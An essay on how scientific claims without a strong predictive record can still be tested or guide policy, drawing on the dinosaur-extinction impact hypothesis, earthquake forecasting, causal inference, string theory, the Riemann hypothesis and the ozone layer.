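The dinosaurs died out about 66 million years ago, along with most other species. In many parts of the world, a thin layer of clay marks this extinction. In the late 1970s the geologist Walter Alvarez and his father Luis, a physicist, wanted to know how long a centimetre of this clay near Gubbio in Italy took to form. They and two chemists measured its iridium, a metal that is very rare in the Earth's crust but much more common in meteorites. In *Extraterrestrial Cause for the Cretaceous-Tertiary Extinction*, Alvarez, Alvarez and colleagues (1980) report that iridium rose to about 30 times its usual level in the Italian clay and 160 times in clay of the same age in Denmark.

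Nobody had predicted this, so a theory built to explain it would only fit a result already known. One existing theory was that a nearby exploding star had caused the extinction. Such an explosion should have delivered about one atom of plutonium-244 for every thousand atoms of iridium, and more than half of the plutonium would still be there. The team found none, although they could have detected a tenth of the expected amount. They rejected the theory, which shows that a claim about the remote past can fail a test.

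They proposed instead that an asteroid had hit the Earth and thrown up enough dust to block the sunlight that plants need. They estimated its mass as

M = sA/(kf),

where s is the iridium in each square centimetre of the layer, A is the Earth's surface area, f is the proportion of iridium in meteorites, and k is the share of the debris that spread around the world. They took k = 0.22 from the 1883 eruption of Krakatoa. The Italian clay implied an asteroid between six and seven kilometres across, and the Danish clay one of about 14. They settled on 10 ± 4 km.

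In *Mass Extinctions Caused by Large Bolide Impacts*, Alvarez (1987) describes how researchers also tested the asteroid theory on rocks that nobody had yet examined. Some critics thought a change in ocean chemistry had drawn the iridium out of seawater, in which case rocks formed on land would not contain it. Carl Orth and his colleagues found the iridium layer in New Mexico, in rocks formed on land. The amount of pollen from flowering plants fell sharply within the same centimetre of rock.

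The geochemist Karl Turekian proposed a test that he expected the theory to fail. The ratio of two forms of the metal osmium is about 1 in meteorites but at least 13 in rocks from the Earth's crust. His measurements ruled out the crust as the source but not volcanoes, which bring up material from deeper in the Earth, where the ratio is also low.

The case against volcanoes came from quartz grains with crossed sets of fractures, which Bruce Bohor and others began finding in the layer in 1984. Geologists had previously seen such grains only at impact craters and nuclear test sites. Alvarez admits that his team hadn't listed this prediction beforehand, but argues that it tests the theory just as well. Since the team didn't use the quartz to build the theory, the quartz is at least use-novel evidence.

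These findings supported an impact, but they didn't show that it had killed the dinosaurs. In Montana, the 17 highest well-preserved dinosaur fossils were about a metre apart on average, and the iridium lay two metres above the topmost one. The palaeontologist William Clemens took the gap as evidence that the dinosaurs had died out before the impact. Alvarez replied that if dinosaurs had been thriving until the impact, and fossils occur at random heights, the chance of a gap of two metres or more would be e⁻² ≈ 14%. The gap therefore didn't justify rejecting the theory, though it hardly supported it either.

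Peter Ward looked for ammonites, extinct relatives of squid, just below the clay. On the Spanish coast he found none within ten metres of it and suspected they had died out thousands of years too early. Later, a short distance away in France, he found them right up to the clay. Cleland (2011) describes this work in *Prediction and Explanation in Historical Natural Science*.

### The crater

In 1980 the team expected the crater to be about 200 km wide but thought there was a two-thirds chance that the asteroid had landed in the ocean, where they would probably never find the crater. Antonio Camargo and Glen Penfield had discovered a buried circular structure in Mexico's Yucatán Peninsula in the 1970s, according to Garrison, Morton and Norman's *An Interactive Annotated World Bibliography of Printed and Digital Works*. Alan Hildebrand and his colleagues argued in *Chicxulub crater* (1991) that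 this structure was the impact crater. It was 180 km across, and its rocks resembled the glass in debris from the time of the extinction. Four laboratories later found the iridium layer inside the crater, as Goderis and colleagues (2021) report in *Globally distributed iridium layer preserved within the Chicxulub impact structure*.

Hildebrand told The Scientist, in *Geology*, that the discovery had dramatically changed the debate. Cleland thinks it was not pivotal, because the iridium and quartz had already convinced most geologists and nobody would have given up the theory if no crater had been found. But a successful search can be strong evidence for a theory even when a failed search would be only weak evidence against it. Suppose researchers had a 20% chance of finding a suitable crater if the theory was true, and a 0.2% chance if it was false. Finding one favours the theory by 100 to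 1, while failing to find one counts against it by only 0.998/0.8, or about 1.25 to 1.

Cleland argues more broadly that predictions rarely play a central part in historical science. The Alvarezes found the iridium by accident, and nobody could have deduced it from an impact, since some meteorites contain very little. Ward's expectation was so vague that the failure in Spain didn't refute it. Cleland also denies that retrodiction was important, but she uses the word to mean deducing a past cause from its traces.

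Turner (2013) replies in *Historical geology* that a prediction needn't follow with certainty. In a looser sense, hypothesis H₁ predicts evidence E better than H₂ does if

P(E | H₁) > P(E | H₂).

A layer of iridium is much more likely after an impact than after a disease among dinosaurs. Turner is right that this difference is enough for a test, and a Bayes factor expresses the same comparison. Cleland is right about how the impact hypothesis began, but much of its later support came from retrodictions that could have failed, including one made by a sceptic.

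An outsider who relied on expert consensus in 1980 would have rejected the theory. The palaeontologist Michael Benton recalls in Discover's *The Day Everything Died* that most geologists and palaeontologists ridiculed it at first, and that it took another decade of evidence to win acceptance.

Even so, historical scientists need to keep a full record of their retrodictions. Alvarez listed 15 tests, "all passed with high marks", before discussing one that had gone badly. His team had suggested that impacts might also have caused the four other great extinctions, but researchers found little sign of the expected iridium. The team had already noted that an icy comet might leave none, which protected the idea from this result.

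A vague theory can survive almost any failed prediction about the past. Some geologists think that ice covered the entire Earth several times more than 550 million years ago. According to their models, almost no sediment would have formed during those periods, but researchers found plenty of it in Oman. Supporters then proposed shorter freezes or some open water. They may be right, but each change of this kind makes the theory harder to test.

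Some past events have left no trace that anyone could find. No one will ever learn how many dinosaurs were alive when the asteroid struck, and agreement among palaeontologists about the number would be only as reliable as the indirect evidence behind it.

### Earthquakes and other chaotic systems

In a chaotic system, small differences at the start grow until they determine the outcome. If an initial error e₀ doubles every T days, then after t days it is

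e₀ × 2^(t/T).

An error of 0.1°C that doubles every two days becomes about 13°C in two weeks. Measuring the starting temperature ten times more accurately would extend the useful forecast by less than a week. Forecasters can still give probabilities, and users can score these over many cases.

Seismologists disagree about whether earthquakes are strictly chaotic, but predicting them poses a similar difficulty. A small slip on a fault may stop or grow into a large earthquake, depending on stresses deep underground that nobody can measure. Moderate earthquakes had struck Parkfield in California about every 22 years since 1857. In 1985 William Bakun and Allan Lindh estimated a 95% chance that the next one would come by 1993. It came in 2004, and the many instruments installed there to monitor the fault detected no clear warning.

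A forecast that assumed a constant rate of one earthquake every 22 years would have given about a 70% chance of none in those eight years, against Bakun and Lindh's 5%. The absence of an earthquake therefore favoured the constant-rate forecast by about 14 to 1. Seismologists could learn from the failure because they had set a clear deadline.

Forecasts of earthquake rates are easier to test because they cover many events. From 2006 to 2010, seismologists compared several forecasts for California, each giving the expected number of earthquakes above about magnitude 5 in each of thousands of small squares. Thirty-one such earthquakes occurred. Suppose two forecasts give the same expected total, but one gives a rate five times as high in every square where an earthquake strikes. If the earthquakes were independent, the Bayes factor favouring that forecast would be 5³¹, or about 5 × 10²¹ to 1.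 Real earthquakes trigger others, so the true figure would be lower, but a few years of data can still clearly distinguish a good forecast from a poor one.

A city can't learn from that record whether its own fault will rupture this decade, but it can use the record to help decide how strong to make its buildings, since a school has to withstand an earthquake whenever it comes. Very large earthquakes are so rare that seismologists must combine cases from around the world, and to do that they need a reason to think distant faults behave alike.

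### Forecasts and interventions

A good forecast may not show what would happen if someone intervened. Suppose that 15% of smokers and 1% of non-smokers get lung cancer, and that most smokers carry a lighter.

| Group | Smokers | Non-smokers | Cancer cases | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 people with lighters | 1,600 | 400 | 244 | 12.2% |
| 8,000 people without | 400 | 7,600 | 136 | 1.7% |

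An insurer could use lighters to forecast cancer very successfully. A health minister who took the forecast as a guide to action might expect a ban on lighters to prevent about 210 cases, by reducing the first group's risk to 1.7%. But if the smokers switched to matches, the ban would prevent none. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes the distinction as

P(cancer | no lighter) ≠ P(cancer | do(no lighter)),

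where "do" means that somebody takes the lighter away.

The minister could test the policy by taking lighters from randomly chosen people and comparing those people with everyone else. A prediction can therefore test a causal claim, but it must be about the effect of an intervention, and a long record of other forecasts can't replace it.

Scientists can't ethically make randomly chosen people smoke for thirty years. In the 1950s the statistician Ronald Fisher suggested that a gene might cause both smoking and lung cancer. Jerome Cornfield and his colleagues replied in 1959 that smokers had about nine times the risk of non-smokers, so if smoking had no effect, the gene would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers. In the lighter example, smoking meets that condition because it is 16 times as common among people with lighters, but nobody had found a gene that was nearly nine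 times as common among smokers. Together with animal experiments and the lower risk among people who quit, this argument made a strong case that smoking causes lung cancer, without a trial.

### String theory

String theory describes particles as tiny vibrating strings and would combine gravity with the other forces. Physicists can't observe its distinctive effects directly, because these would appear at energies around a million billion times higher than the Large Hadron Collider reaches. Many have nonetheless worked on the theory for decades.

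The philosopher Richard Dawid (not the statistician A. P. Dawid) defended string theorists' confidence in their theory in *String Theory and the Scientific Method* (2013). He points out that physicists have searched hard for another theory that does the same job and have not found one. String theory has also explained things it was not designed to explain. Earlier theories in particle physics with similar support, such as the one that predicted the Higgs boson, later passed experimental tests.

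The argument from missing alternatives has some force. Suppose there is a 10% chance that few theories could solve the problem, in which case string theory has a 50% chance of being true. If many could, its chance is 1%. Its overall probability is then 5.9%. Suppose also that decades of searching would fail to find a rival 80% of the time if there were few possible theories and, because the problem is hard, 40% of the time even if there were many. A failed search then raises the probability of string theory to about 10%. The increase would be smaller if the problem were so hard that physicists would probably fail either way.

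The argument from past success depends on a list of past cases that fairly includes failures. In the 1970s physicists admired a theory called SU(5), which united three of the four fundamental forces and implied that protons decay. By the mid-1980s experiments had ruled out the decay rate it predicted. Someone who remembered the successful prediction of the Higgs boson but forgot SU(5) would be too confident in untested theories.

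The cosmologists George Ellis and Joseph Silk argued in *Nature* in 2014 that elegance and explanatory power can't replace experiments. They proposed asking supporters of a theory what observation would persuade them it was wrong. They also feared that if physicists relaxed their standards, the public would find it harder to see why well-tested science deserves more trust than speculation.

Dawid doesn't claim that his arguments can replace experiments, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to. His arguments may give physicists a good reason to keep working on string theory, but they give outsiders little reason to believe it, especially since the people best able to judge whether there are alternatives have often built their careers on the theory.

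### Events with no precedent

Some events can be forecast, but no one has a record of forecasting anything like them. By 2026 rival powers had possessed nuclear weapons for 77 years without a nuclear war. If the chance of war were 1% a year, the probability of going that long without one would be 46%. If the chance were 0.1% a year, the probability would be 93%. Those 77 years therefore favour the lower figure by only 2 to 1, although the two figures have very different implications for anyone planning a century ahead.

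Analysts often break such an event into steps, because there may be records for some of them. Engineers know how often warning systems give false alarms, for example. But the uncertainty compounds across the steps. If an event needs five steps, and each has a probability between 50% and 90% once the earlier ones have happened, the overall probability could be anywhere from 3% to 59%.

*Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation* (2026) calls catastrophic risk from AI an extraordinary claim that rests on stories and improvised models, and asks for research that has withstood scrutiny and replication. A post on the blog Planned Obsolescence accepts that the arguments for the risk are speculative, but warns that waiting for evidence as strong as the evidence against tobacco could be fatal because AI is changing faster than scientists can study it.

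### Mathematics and values

In mathematics, no number of successful predictions is enough to establish a general claim. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed a hypothesis about the distribution of prime numbers, in which infinitely many points, the non-trivial zeros of a certain function, all lie on one line. By 2020 computers had checked more than 12 trillion of these zeros without finding an exception, and most mathematicians believed the Riemann hypothesis, but neither the checks nor the belief proved it.

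Mathematicians had good reason to be cautious about relying on checked cases. A standard formula for estimating how many primes lie below a given number has given too high a figure for every large number checked. Yet J. E. Littlewood proved in 1914 that the formula is sometimes too low. The first such case is probably near 10³¹⁶, which is far too large for anyone to count the primes below it.

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude (Understanding AI newsletter, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). According to the Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The community certified it the next day, after several independent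 checks. An outsider doesn't need to know how many experts find the argument convincing, but still has to trust the checking program and the mathematicians who confirm that the formal statement matches Riemann's hypothesis.

No observation or proof can settle what people ought to do. Suppose a space agency can push an asteroid off course, but a partial failure would move the impact from one country to another. Astronomers can estimate the probability of each outcome, but those probabilities don't determine whether it is right to put the second country at risk to save the first.

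In the discussion of Donis's article, the forum member Vanadium 50 complained that people often present such judgments as science. One of his examples was the view in 2020 that authorities should stop protests against lockdowns because they spread disease, but allow other protests because their cause was important. Epidemiologists can estimate how many infections a protest will lead to, but they have no special knowledge of how important its cause is.

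### Can science guide policy without a predictive record?

Donis's conclusion that science without a good predictive record can't guide policy is too broad, even for global poverty, his own example. In the late 1990s, Mexico's government began paying poor families to keep their children in school, starting with 320 villages chosen at random from 506. Enrolment rose in those villages compared with the rest. In a 2015 study of six countries, researchers gave some very poor households an animal or another asset, along with training and temporary support. A year after the support ended, they consumed about 5% more than similar households that received nothing. The programme did badly in Honduras, where many of the chickens given to households died.

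A minister choosing between cash payments and livestock needs evidence about those programmes in places like hers, and a few trials, including the failures, are much better than nothing. She doesn't need to forecast which poor countries will become rich, which Donis could fairly say nobody can do.

Some decisions also have to be made before there is a track record of predictions. When a forum member suggested making no decision where people disagree, Donis replied that this is sometimes impossible, though he thought such cases were much rarer than politicians assume. A commenter on *Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation* adds that keeping things as they are is also a decision, and may have no better evidence behind it than the alternative.

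Governments faced this problem with the ozone layer. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that gases used in refrigerators and spray cans would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. Later forecasts were poor. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences estimated the eventual loss at about 16%, and in 1984 it estimated 2–4%. No model predicted the hole over Antarctica that British scientists reported in 1985. In 1987 governments agreed to limit the gases, before scientists had fully established what caused the hole. The gases turned out to be responsible, and the ozone layer is now recovering.

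Under a strict reading of Donis's rule, scientists had nothing useful to tell governments in 1987. Yet parts of the argument were well tested, even though the forecast as a whole was not. Chemists had measured the relevant reactions in the laboratory, and others had found the gases in the air. The case shows that useful knowledge can exist despite a poor overall record. It doesn't show that untested warnings are usually right, because it is a single success and warnings that proved right are easy to remember.

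Expert judgment can help even when it is imprecise. Suppose that evacuating a valley below a damaged dam would cost C, and that a collapse without an evacuation would cost L. If evacuation prevents the whole loss, it is worthwhile when the probability of collapse, p, satisfies

p > C/L.

If L is 100 times C, the threshold is 1%. Engineers who have never seen a dam quite like this one might put the chance of collapse between 5% and 20%. Even if they have overestimated it fivefold, the valley's residents should probably leave. If the engineers' range were 0.2% to 5%, it wouldn't settle whether to evacuate, and the authorities would have to decide how cautious to be. Either way, the residents need to hear the range as well as a recommendation.

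Donis admits that some people have better judgment than others in fields without a predictive record. He says that doctors and lawyers practise arts that science may inform, and that recognizing the good ones is also an art. He and his critics therefore disagree partly about whether to call such judgment science, but a patient would be unwise to ignore it in either case.

The best defence of his strict view is that it prevents weak claims from gaining credibility by association with strong ones. Astronomers have earned their authority through thousands of successful forecasts. If any scientist can claim the same authority by speaking for "science", the public can't tell a tested claim from a guess, and may distrust both when the guess turns out to be wrong. Bite-mark analysts benefited from this confusion for decades because jurors regarded their testimony as forensic science, like DNA evidence.

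The post on Planned Obsolescence makes a similar case by comparing science to a court. Judges exclude rumours that might be true because admitting them would convict more innocent people, and scientific standards are slow for the same reason. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much carbon dioxide would warm the Earth, about eighty years before scientists came close to a consensus. But relaxing the standards to let in the next Arrhenius would also let in many cranks, and the post warns that this is more likely to lead to vaccine bans than to wise regulation.

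Stating uncertainty offers only partial protection. Vanadium 50 cites the economist Charles Manski, who studies what he calls "incredible certitude". Politicians want a single number, so the scientists who supply one tend to have the most influence, even if their assumptions are wrong. A range can also be too narrow, and nobody can check its calibration without a record.

These are good reasons to give untested claims less authority than an asteroid forecast, but not to ignore them. Donis thinks scientists who know too little should tell the public that they have no guidance to give. That is right when they have no relevant evidence, but when they have some, they could give their best estimate and its range, and add that nobody has yet been able to test estimates of this kind.
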